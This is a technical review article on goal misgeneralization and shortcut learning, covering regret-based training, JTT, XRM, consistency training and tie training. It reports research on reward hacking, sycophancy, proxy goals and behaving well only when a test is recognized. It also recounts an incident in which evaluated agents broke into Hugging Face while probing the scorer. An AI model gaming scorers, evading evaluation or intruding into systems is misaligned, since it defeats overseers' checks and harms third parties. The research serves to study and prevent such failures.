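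In one maze, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the best return is $0.999^{19}$, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.98. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the mouse still earns nothing, but its regret is zero because no policy could have done better. Measuring errors by regret therefore excludes impossible situations but not incompetence, because a mouse that gets lost and never reaches accessible cheese has the same regret as one that prefers the corner.

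They then define when a proxy goal causes trouble. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the intended goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case has $\alpha$ near zero and $\beta$ near one.

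Theorem 1 is the result about ordinary training from the discussion of CoinRun. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may stop at a policy that always pursues the proxy. The theorem also implies that if pursuing the proxy loses such a policy more than $C$ in each distinguishing level, its return in deployment is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, the training loss is at most 0.01 and the deployment loss is more than 0.72.

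Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. For each policy, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which that policy's regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that makes this highest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

When the policy can observe which level it is in, it can behave optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. In the example above, its deployment loss would be at most 0.02. The share $\alpha$ does not appear in the result, because the adversary can choose distinguishing levels however rare they are in the original training data.

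Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies meeting this criterion are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every possible distribution of levels. But the same $\varepsilon$ is much stricter in Theorem 2 than in Theorem 1. An average loss of 0.02 allows complete failure in 2% of levels, whereas a worst-case regret of 0.02 requires nearly perfect behaviour in all of them. Under Theorem 2, the difficulty is finding the levels where the policy does worst and training on them successfully, rather than having enough rare levels.

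Minimizing the worst-case regret resembles group DRO, except that the adversary has to find the bad cases without group labels. Comparing the agent's return with the best achievable return is essential. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized the agent's return instead, it filled its collection with levels in which the agent earned nothing. In the cheese maze, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it chose were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

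The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything relevant. If two levels look identical to the agent but require opposite actions, no policy can do well in both, so some regret is unavoidable. An agent trained to minimize its worst-case regret then has no incentive to improve in other levels once its regret there falls below that amount. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound for this effect and cite a refinement of the criterion that could address it. Agents outside small games rarely observe their whole situation, so this limitation probably matters more for them than for the mouse.

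Researchers can calculate regret without identifying the proxy, because the formula contains only the intended reward, the policy and the best achievable return. However, the reward must be correct in the rare situations where the proxy and the intended goal diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and say that Liu and colleagues made the same one about outcome labels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that designers may specify the reward wrongly in exactly these cases. If the reward favoured the proxy there, a policy that pursued the proxy would have no regret in those situations.

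### What the regret experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is going to the top left corner, where the cheese usually lies. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is going to the dish, which usually shares a square with the cheese. Their version of Keys and Chests normally has 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

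They compared ordinary training with two methods that keep a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. The first, a version of prioritized level replay (PLR), samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the current policy's regret in each and keeps the levels where it is highest. ACCEL also makes random edits to levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. Training repeatedly on levels from the buffer has much the same purpose as counting the error set many times in JTT, but the buffer changes throughout training, while JTT's error set normally stays fixed.

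Regret is hard to estimate because nobody usually knows the best achievable return. The researchers tried an exact calculation, which is possible in these small mazes, and a practical estimate that uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. The results were:

- In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%.
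- ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.
- PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods.
- In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training.

The last failure comes from the estimate of the best achievable return. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels of Keys and Chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. The highest return it has seen is then lower than the best achievable one, so its estimated regret is too small and the adversary passes over the levels that would have corrected it. An agent's own returns are therefore a poor standard for judging its errors in situations where it has never behaved well. This is a serious obstacle for complex tasks, where no graph algorithm can calculate the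 best achievable return.

The regret-based methods also performed poorly when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, and could not amplify them when there were none. ACCEL overcame this only when its edits could create distinguishing levels, for instance by moving the cheese to a random position. It then generalized correctly even when the original training levels included none. The designer did not need to know that the corner was a proxy, but the edits had to be able to change the cheese's position. A feature that nobody thought to vary would stay fixed under this method too.

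Some trained agents still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. Training with the regret-based methods also took about twice as long as ordinary training in the cheese worlds, at 80 minutes against 40. In Cheese on a Dish, agents given 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were still less robust than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether low returns came from pursuing the proxy by checking that the agents did well in non-distinguishing levels and measuring how much reward they would have earned for the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones. These checks required a definition of the proxy. In Keys and Chests, they found the proxy hard to define as a reward, so they reported the average number of keys the agent carried instead. Regret was enough to find the relevant levels without a definition of the proxy,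 but not to explain the low returns.

The experiments used regret to train better agents, and the researchers did not ask whether a person could use it to discover an unnamed proxy. To get a closer counterpart to JTT's error set, one could freeze an ordinarily trained agent, calculate its regret in many levels and inspect the levels with the highest regret. In the cheese maze, a person would probably see the mouse sitting in the corner, which is easier to interpret than a misclassified bird because the mouse's whole route is visible. But the high-regret levels would also include those in which the mouse got lost.

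### A formatting cue and a needless search

So far the evidence comes from small games. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many known examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems, and none is nearly as severe as arguments about catastrophic AI goals require. The paper notes that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

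An agent that can explain a mistake may still make it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers placed a language-model agent in grid worlds where a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent's paths still differed substantially depending on whether the key was there. This is a much milder failure than running past the coin, and it could easily go unnoticed if we recorded only whether the agent reached its goal.

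Yang and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to choose a tool for the wrong reason. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, access to web search and a Python interpreter. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which search helps answer, and 500 mathematics questions from the DeepMath set, which Python helps solve. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

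In each training run the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions. One cue was a line imitating a reference to a web index, another was a tag with the word "REFERENCE", and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between tags. None of them affects whether a question needs a search. To measure reliance on the cue, they took mathematics questions $x$ and compared how often the agent searched with the cue and without it:

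$$\Delta=\hat\pi(\text{search}\mid x,\text{cue})-\hat\pi(\text{search}\mid x)$$

They did this on DeepMath and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems that the agent had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath searches, with / without cue | GSM8K searches, with / without cue | GSM8K accuracy, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |
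| "REFERENCE" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |

The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index line on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The agent could search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so an error set based on final answers would leave out most of the needless searches. The answer tags lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points, but the agent searched on only 9.5% of the questions that carried them. The searches therefore cannot account for the whole loss, and some of the errors an inspector collected would have another cause.

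In these runs the cue appeared with every factual question and no mathematics question, so the minority groups were empty. Yang and colleagues then varied the share of questions with the answer-tag cue that called for search. The effect disappeared at 70%, but at 80% the cue still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, so the agent learned the shortcut even though a fifth of the cued questions were counterexamples. One likely reason is that a reward for final answers hardly penalizes a needless search. The threshold is uncertain because the researchers trained one model for 30 steps, with one random seed per condition.

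The shortcut appeared only for search. When Yang and colleagues added cues that suggest programming, such as a notebook header, to the mathematics questions, the agent did not learn to run Python needlessly on factual ones. Its accuracy on mathematics also stayed at about 45–50%, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The researchers suggest that an agent must learn to use a tool well before it can associate a cue with that tool. To check whether the type of cue explained the difference, they swapped the cues. Search cues on mathematics questions again produced no shortcut, and programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. So competence may be necessary, but the association also seems to form more readily when the cue already suggests the tool. Because the agent learned only one tool well, the experiment cannot establish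 either condition in general.

Their remedy was to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary for the question, and the agent lost 0.5 for every unnecessary call. In all six comparisons, search rates on mathematics questions with a cue fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on those questions rose. The published results for this remedy cover only mathematics questions, so they do not show whether the penalty also discouraged necessary searches on factual questions.

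The judge supplied an outcome label for the agent's choice of tool, an intermediate decision that the original reward had ignored. With that label, the needless searches would enter an error set, even if the judge did not know which cue was misleading the agent. But somebody first had to suspect that tool choice was worth checking, and the researchers could measure the shortcut only because they had planted the cue. The group framework carries over well here, as long as the label covers the decision that the shortcut affects.

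In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents' main motive, as METR reconstructed it, was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If the agents were studying the system that produced the scores, what could have served as the outcome label? Which situations would an engineer have grouped together, and which episodes would have entered the error set, before anyone knew that the scorer was a target?

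## The need for correct outcome labels

Suppose one of those agents had found a way to get a passing score without doing the task. The scorer would have recorded a success, and an error set built from its records would have left that episode out. Something similar could happen with Waterbirds. If a labeller had judged by the scenery and marked all 56 waterbirds on land as landbirds, the predictions of a model that relied on the background would match those labels, and none of the 56 pictures would enter the error set.

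"Annotation-free" methods don't need group labels on the training examples, but they still need an outcome label for each one. Most of them, including JTT, also need group labels on a validation set, a separate set of examples that engineers use to choose a model's settings.

Wrong outcome labels can also do more damage here than in ordinary training. The most useful errors come from the rare examples in which the shortcut and the intended feature disagree, and there may be only a few dozen of those. A wrong label can also put an example into the error set. If the reference model correctly classifies a gull as a waterbird but somebody has labelled it a landbird, the gull counts as an error, and JTT with its Waterbirds settings would count the wrong label 100 times.

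### When the proxy and the goal come apart

For an agent, the outcome label is a reward or a verdict from an overseer, which may be a person, a program or another model. Whether the agent's errors can expose a proxy goal depends on the training episodes and the overseer.

In the original CoinRun levels, the proxy and the intended goal always led to the same behavior, so even with a correct reward, the only errors to collect were ordinary ones, such as dying on the way.

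The method can work if the intended goal and the proxy favor different behavior in some training episodes and the overseer judges those episodes correctly. An agent that follows the proxy then loses reward in those episodes, so its errors can reveal the proxy. The Waterbirds dataset meets the same condition for classifiers, since its minority pictures have correct labels.

If the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions and the overseer rewards the proxy, the error set will record intended behavior as mistakes. An agent that follows the proxy gets full reward, while one that pursues the intended goal loses reward. Even with an accurate overseer, a system that behaves as intended only when it recognizes a test would leave no errors to collect.

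Many overseers will judge some of these episodes correctly and others wrongly. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 10,000 episodes are proxy-distinguishing, and that two agents each make ordinary errors in 2% of the other 9,900. One agent follows the proxy in all 100 distinguishing episodes, and the other pursues the intended goal in all of them. Each agent then has 198 failures unrelated to the proxy, and the overseer flags all of them.

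| Distinguishing episodes the overseer judges correctly | Flagged episodes of the proxy-following agent | Share that reveal the proxy | Flagged episodes of the agent with the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 + 198 = 298 | 34% | 0 + 198 = 198 |
| 50 | 50 + 198 = 248 | 20% | 50 + 198 = 248 |
| 10 | 10 + 198 = 208 | 5% | 90 + 198 = 288 |
| None | 0 + 198 = 198 | 0% | 100 + 198 = 298 |

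If the overseer is accurate, an inspector who reads 20 flagged episodes of the proxy-following agent can expect about seven to involve the proxy. If the overseer is right a tenth of the time, the inspector can expect one. The less accurate overseer also passes 97.9% of the proxy-following agent's episodes and 97.1% of the episodes of the agent with the intended goal, so a company that chose between the agents by score would choose the wrong one.

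Retraining on the flagged episodes could make matters worse. Suppose the agent has the intended goal and the overseer is right in 10 of the 100 distinguishing episodes. If an engineer counts each flagged episode 100 times, the 90 misjudged episodes have a total weight of 9,000 in favour of the proxy, against 10 for the intended goal. Retraining would then teach the agent a proxy goal it did not have.

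The result is different if the first agent follows the proxy. The method then flags the 10 correctly judged episodes, which have a total weight of 1,000 in favour of the intended goal, while the 90 misjudged episodes have a total weight of 90 in favour of the proxy. In this example, retraining can still favour the intended goal when the overseer is usually wrong, even though an inspector would find little in the error set. But to rely on this, the engineer would already have to know that the first agent followed the proxy, which is what the method was supposed to reveal.

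A careful person who read the 90 wrongly flagged episodes might notice that the agent had behaved well and the overseer had labeled the episodes incorrectly. This works only if the reader can judge the episodes better than the overseer did, for example because the reader has more time for each one.

Random mistakes are less harmful than mistakes that favour the proxy. Suppose the overseer gives the wrong verdict in a random 2% of all episodes. About 98 of the proxy-following agent's 100 distinguishing episodes are still flagged, along with about 388 others, so about 20% of the flagged episodes reveal the proxy. The share is the same when the overseer rewards the proxy half the time, but then half of the revealing episodes are missing from the flagged set. With random mistakes, nearly all of them are in the set, and the inspector only has to read more episodes to find them.

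### Group labels for choosing the settings

Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by training many versions and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They then chose again by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. They did the same for Learning from Failure and for CVaR DRO, which minimizes the loss on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

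| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, chosen by average accuracy | CelebA, chosen by worst-group accuracy | CelebA, chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Without the group labels, JTT did worse on both datasets than ordinary training, which reached 72.6% and 47.2% with them. Choosing models by average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker regularization, the penalty that discourages a network from fitting every detail of its training data. Both make it easier for a reference model to memorize the minority examples, which then no longer appear among its errors.

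JTT can work with few group labels. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 pictures, and fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with a twentieth, or 993 pictures. Labelling 119 backgrounds might take someone an hour, which is hardly an obstacle. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the person must already know about the shortcut to define the groups.

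### Cross-Risk Minimization

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, argue that needing such labels defeats the purpose of inferring groups. Their method, Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), replaces the validation labels with a signal from the training data. It trains two classifiers, called twins, to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, and collects their mistakes:

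1. Assign each training example at random to one of the twins. Each twin learns only from its own half.
2. During training, ask each twin to classify the examples in the other half, which it has not learned from. If it confidently gives a different answer from the current label, replace the label with the twin's answer, with a probability that grows with its confidence.
3. Train several pairs of twins with different settings, and keep the pair with the most changed labels at the end.
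4. Put an example in one environment if either twin misclassifies it, and in the other if both get it right. Combine the two environments with the outcome labels to get groups.
5. Train a new model on the original data with those groups, for instance with group DRO. The twins can divide the validation set in the same way, which provides the groups for choosing that model's settings.

The probability of replacing a label in the second step is

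$$\Big(p-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

where $p$ is the twin's confidence in its answer and $n$ is the number of classes. With two classes, an answer at 90% confidence replaces the label with probability 0.8, one at 60% with probability 0.2, and a coin-flip answer never does. At the start of training, when the twins are guessing, few labels change.

The split into halves deals with memorization. JTT's reference model classifies pictures it was trained on, so it may get a waterbird on land right only because it has seen that picture. Each twin trains on only one half, so it cannot have memorized the pictures in the other. The labels are changed because ordinarily trained twins would classify roughly half of the minority pictures correctly, and those pictures would end up in the wrong environment. When a twin mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird and its answer replaces the label,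 the picture becomes another example of a landbird on land, and the twins learn to rely on the background even more.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the inferred groups with four training methods on seven datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy for group DRO on five of the datasets, using groups from three sources. They always measured the final result with the datasets' own group labels.

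| Dataset | Outcome labels as the only groups | Groups supplied with the dataset | Groups from XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Coloured digits | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

The means over all seven datasets were 61.6%, 70.1% and 78.1%. XRM's lead over the supplied groups comes entirely from the coloured digits. Without them, the means are 80.1% for the supplied groups and 79.5% for XRM, which is still a strong result for a method that uses no group labels. One XRM run on Waterbirds took 10 minutes, while Learning to Split, a competing method, took 20 hours on the same hardware.

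The results depend on what engineers do with the groups afterwards. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded examples until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6% with XRM's groups, 71.1% with the supplied groups and 65.4% with outcome labels alone. Another method, BAM, also does well without group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues list its mean on the first four datasets in the table as 79.8%, against 80.4% for XRM. Their figures for JTT without group labels, 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, are higher than Liu and colleagues' own but still poor.

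The experiment closest to finding an unanticipated shortcut used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with no group labels. Among the planes and deer that the twins classified correctly, typical pictures showed planes against blue sky and deer in green landscapes. The misclassified pictures were less typical. A person comparing the two sets can see that background colour probably helped. Researchers had suspected backgrounds long before 2024, so this was not a hard test, but the twins' errors revealed the pattern without anyone labelling the backgrounds.

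XRM doesn't need group labels, but it still relies on correct outcome labels. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that an earlier method, CrossSplit, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses their confident mistakes on the unseen half. CrossSplit treats those mistakes as signs that the recorded label is wrong and corrects it, whereas XRM treats them as signs that the example belongs to a minority group. The mistakes look the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which interpretation applies.

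If the overseer in the hypothetical example judges 10 of the 100 distinguishing episodes correctly, a model that follows the proxy would disagree with those 10 verdicts, just as it would with labelling errors. A tool that cleans up labels might replace them with the proxy's answers, deleting the only evidence against the proxy. XRM could collect them instead. If the overseer rewarded the proxy in all 100 episodes, XRM would find nothing to collect, because the twins would agree with every verdict.

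Random label errors seem less of a threat. On the coloured digits, XRM's groups led to 69.7% accuracy, not far below the 75% ceiling that random label errors impose there. XRM's rule for choosing the twins could be more vulnerable, because a dataset with many wrong labels also produces many confident mistakes. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels tracked worst-group accuracy closely, but Pezeshki and colleagues could check this only because Waterbirds has group labels. XRM also needs some examples in which the shortcut fails. It assumes that the shortcut is the feature a network learns fastest, and the next section examines that assumption.

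### A model's own outputs as labels

If correct labels are hard to get, a model's own answers might seem like a substitute. Language-model developers already use them in consistency training, which trains a model without labelled answers to respond similarly to related inputs or across repeated attempts. Africa and Mani tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). One method samples three answers to each question and trains the model on its most confident answer. Another keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in a different format.

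The researchers trained 108 open language models, called "model organisms", to misbehave in a known way. They measured how often each one misbehaved, had it produce new training answers with a consistency method, trained it on those answers and measured again.

One group of models learned a shortcut while being trained to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Africa and Mani kept only positive reviews that mentioned "ambiance" and negative reviews that did not, so every training review fitted both "judge the sentiment" and "look for ambiance". They tested the models on 4,279 reviews in which the presence or absence of "ambiance" suggested the wrong sentiment.

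Consistency training did not systematically change the model's reliance on the shortcut. Reliance on "ambiance" fell in 50% of 173 runs and rose or stayed the same in the rest. For the five methods that generate new answers, the average change was under 4 percentage points. This is expected if agreement doesn't show which rule the model uses, since a model that looks for "ambiance" can agree with itself as well as one that reads the whole review.

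Two of the seven methods instead train the model to respond the same way to a prompt with a misleading cue and to the same prompt without it. On the reviews, one lowered reliance on the shortcut by an average of 13.2 points and the other raised it by 9.5, but neither change was statistically significant. Both methods also require someone to know the cue in order to write the two versions of the prompt.

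Consistency training worsened a different proxy, agreeing with the user. Africa and Mani trained models on about 20 arithmetic exchanges in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The user was always right in training, so a model that just agreed did as well as one that checked the answer. Afterwards the models confirmed wrong answers too. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. But it reduced reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, in 63% of 175 runs, and the broad misbehaviour that follows training on risky financial advice in 72% of 160 runs.

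The researchers' explanation is that reward hacking takes many forms, while agreeing with the user is a stable habit. When an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts, their answers diverged about ten times as much on the reward-hacking tasks as on the sycophancy tasks. If the explanation is right, consistency training would weaken a habit that varies between attempts and strengthen a stable one. A proxy goal that an agent pursues competently in many situations seems more like the stable kind, although that is an inference from two examples.

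They also derive a condition for methods that generate $k$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned, and let $S_{(k)}$ be the highest of the $k$ scores. Then

$$P(\text{the selected answer is misaligned})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big]$$

The highest score tends to rise with $k$, so selection increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned and reduces it if they are less often misaligned. If the score is the model's confidence and the model has learned a proxy thoroughly, its most confident answers may well be the ones that follow the proxy, and selection would then reinforce the proxy.

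In the experiments, however, $\eta$ was mostly flat, varying by less than 10 points across scores, and a single answer without selection often worked as well as several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect came from training on text with a different distribution from the model's ordinary output. Sycophancy was an exception. Training on one plain answer per prompt lowered it by only 0.7 points, while a method in which the model revises its own draft raised it by 7.8 points. They induced every misbehaviour artificially and did not test scheming.

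Earlier studies had found that the paired-prompt methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different results to the starting models. The models in the earlier studies usually gave honest answers when a prompt had no misleading cue, and those answers served as correct labels. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as labels were often sycophantic too. In the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions, whose earlier training had included feedback from people. Training on a model's own outputs can spread good behaviour from one kind of prompt to another, but people must first train the model to behave well on some prompts.

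### Pairs of equally good answers

Another possible substitute is a judgement that two answers are equally good. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose using such pairs in a method they call tie training. They study models that learn from preferences, in particular through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers to a prompt people preferred. They connect the shortcuts these models learn to sycophancy and excessive length in present models, and potentially to severe goal misgeneralization in later ones.

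*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) reports that training on preferences makes a model care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even with unlimited data and no wrong preferences. Correct labels are therefore not enough to prevent a model from learning a proxy goal, even where they would be enough to expose one.

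The simplest version of the theory treats the model's reward as a weighted sum of features. Suppose the core features determine how good an answer is and the spurious features merely correlate with it. The model's margin between two answers, the reward it gives one minus the reward it gives the other, is

$$m=\beta\,(\theta_c\cdot\Delta\phi_c+\theta_s\cdot\Delta\phi_s)$$

where $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ are the differences in core and spurious features, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$ are the weights training has given them, and $\beta$ is a constant. If two answers are equally good because their core features match, the first term vanishes, and any preference the model has between them comes from spurious features. Tie training adds such pairs to the data and marks either answer as the winner with equal probability. The average loss on a pair is

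$$\ell=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a margin into a probability. If the model prefers one answer by a margin of 2, its loss is about 0.13 when the random label agrees and 2.13 when it disagrees, for an average of 1.13. With a margin of zero, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training therefore pushes the margin towards zero by shrinking the weight on whatever spurious features differ between the two answers. This works without anyone identifying those features, as long as the answers differ in them and are equally good.

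Tie training depends entirely on the judgement that the two answers are equally good. Suppose an overseer sees only the sum of quality and flattery. If the overseer calls two answers equal and one is better by one unit, it must also be less flattering by one unit. Ignoring $\beta$, the model's margin on this pair is the weight on quality minus the weight on flattery. Training pushes that difference to zero, so the model learns to weight flattery as heavily as quality, which is the overseer's mistake. With a correct tie, the two answers would match in quality and the same procedure would remove the weight on flattery. This argument follows from the formula, not from an experiment, but it shows that tie training has the same weakness as the error set when the overseer rewards the proxy.

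Ties also differ in how much they help, and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose among them. The model learns nothing from a tie on which it is already indifferent. The paper's rule that needs less computation keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction, which requires only running the model and its starting version on each pair. Under some simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that this is the best rule on average when only the margins are known. In simulations that matched the theory, 100 ties chosen this way worked as well as about 300 chosen at random.

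They then tried the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. In one task the model recommended one of two hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance and star rating, plus a fixed random amount, while seven other fields, such as the building's age, correlated with it. The test reversed those correlations. With 500 ties, the model chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time when the researchers had selected the ties by margin and 74.6% when they had selected them at random. In a second task, the preferred answer was always the safe one and usually contained more of a certain emoji. When the unsafe answer contained more of the emoji, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

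To make the ties, the researchers took a preferred answer and changed only its spurious features, by swapping the seven hotel fields or removing the emoji. This guaranteed that the two answers in each pair were almost equally good, but the researchers had to know the shortcut beforehand. They state that they do not address how to construct reliable ties, and that natural preference data would need alterations that preserve an answer's value. The experiments therefore support the claim that ties reduce reliance on a shortcut, but they do not test this for a shortcut that nobody had identified.

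The margins could also be used to detect proxy goals, though the experiments did not try this. An inspector could sort pairs of equally good answers by how strongly the model prefers one of them. This would give something like an error set, even if the proxy and the goal never diverged in the training data. The inspector could then read the pairs with the strongest preferences and look for what the favoured answers have in common. The findings would depend on how the pairs differ. In the hotel task, this method might show which of the seven fields the model had come to rely on, but it could not reveal reliance on an eighth field that nobody had thought to swap.

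## The assumption that the shortcut is simpler than the goal

EIIL found useful groups in the coloured digits because its reference model relied on colour, which was the shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) showed that the training data could be exactly the same if the designers had wanted the model to rely on colour and the digit's shape had been the shortcut. A method that uses only the examples and their labels therefore could not tell which feature the designers meant.

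Their example has a binary label $Y$ and two binary features, the digit's shape $X_1$ and its colour $X_2$. The data come from two environments of equal size, and nobody recorded which environment each example came from. The data could have arisen in either of two ways:

- If shape is the intended feature, it matches the label in 75% of examples in both environments. Colour matches the label in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other, which averages 85%.
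- If colour is the intended feature, it matches the label in 85% of examples in both environments. Shape matches the label in 80% of examples in one environment and 70% in the other, which averages 75%.

In both processes, whether shape matches the label is independent of whether colour does. The probability of each combination is therefore a simple product.

| Features that match the label | If shape is intended | If colour is intended |
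|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 | 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 | 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 |

More data would not help, since the two columns agree exactly. Knowing the environments would show which feature is the intended one, because only that feature matches the label equally often in both.

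Theorem 1 makes the point general. Let $X_v$ be the intended features and $X_s$ the shortcuts in data from several environments, with $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$. Then there are other features $X'_v$ and $X'_s$ that, together with some noise variables, generate the same distribution $P(X,Y)$, where

$$X'_v\neq X_v\quad\text{and}\quad X'_v\cap X_s\neq\emptyset$$

In other words, there is always another account of how the data arose in which at least one shortcut counts as an intended feature.

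### Reversing shape and colour

Lin and colleagues built both versions of the coloured digits and trained the same methods on each. The table gives each method's accuracy on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the intended feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Invariant learning with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
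| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |

For the methods that were not given environments, the training problem was the same whether colour or shape was intended, and each method learned much the same thing in both cases. Ordinary training and Learning from Failure mostly relied on colour, so they did well only when colour was intended. EIIL relied on shape, so it did well only when shape was intended. Only the method with known environments switched between colour and shape depending on which was intended.

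EIIL's score of 17.8% is an example of a failure Creager and colleagues had described, in which the intended feature predicts the training labels better than the shortcut does. Lin and colleagues' second experiment shows how much this matters. They simulated data in which the shortcut matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and less often in the second half, while the intended feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout. The table gives each method's worst accuracy over four test sets.

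| Shortcut's match in the second half | Its average match | Ordinary training | EIIL | Known environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.5% |
| 80% | about 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 83.3% |
| 90% | about 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 76.5% |

EIIL did much worse than ordinary training when the shortcut was the weaker predictor, about the same when the two features were equally predictive, and much better when the shortcut was the stronger predictor. When the researchers lowered the intended feature's match with the label to 80%, so that the shortcut was always stronger, EIIL beat ordinary training in all three settings.

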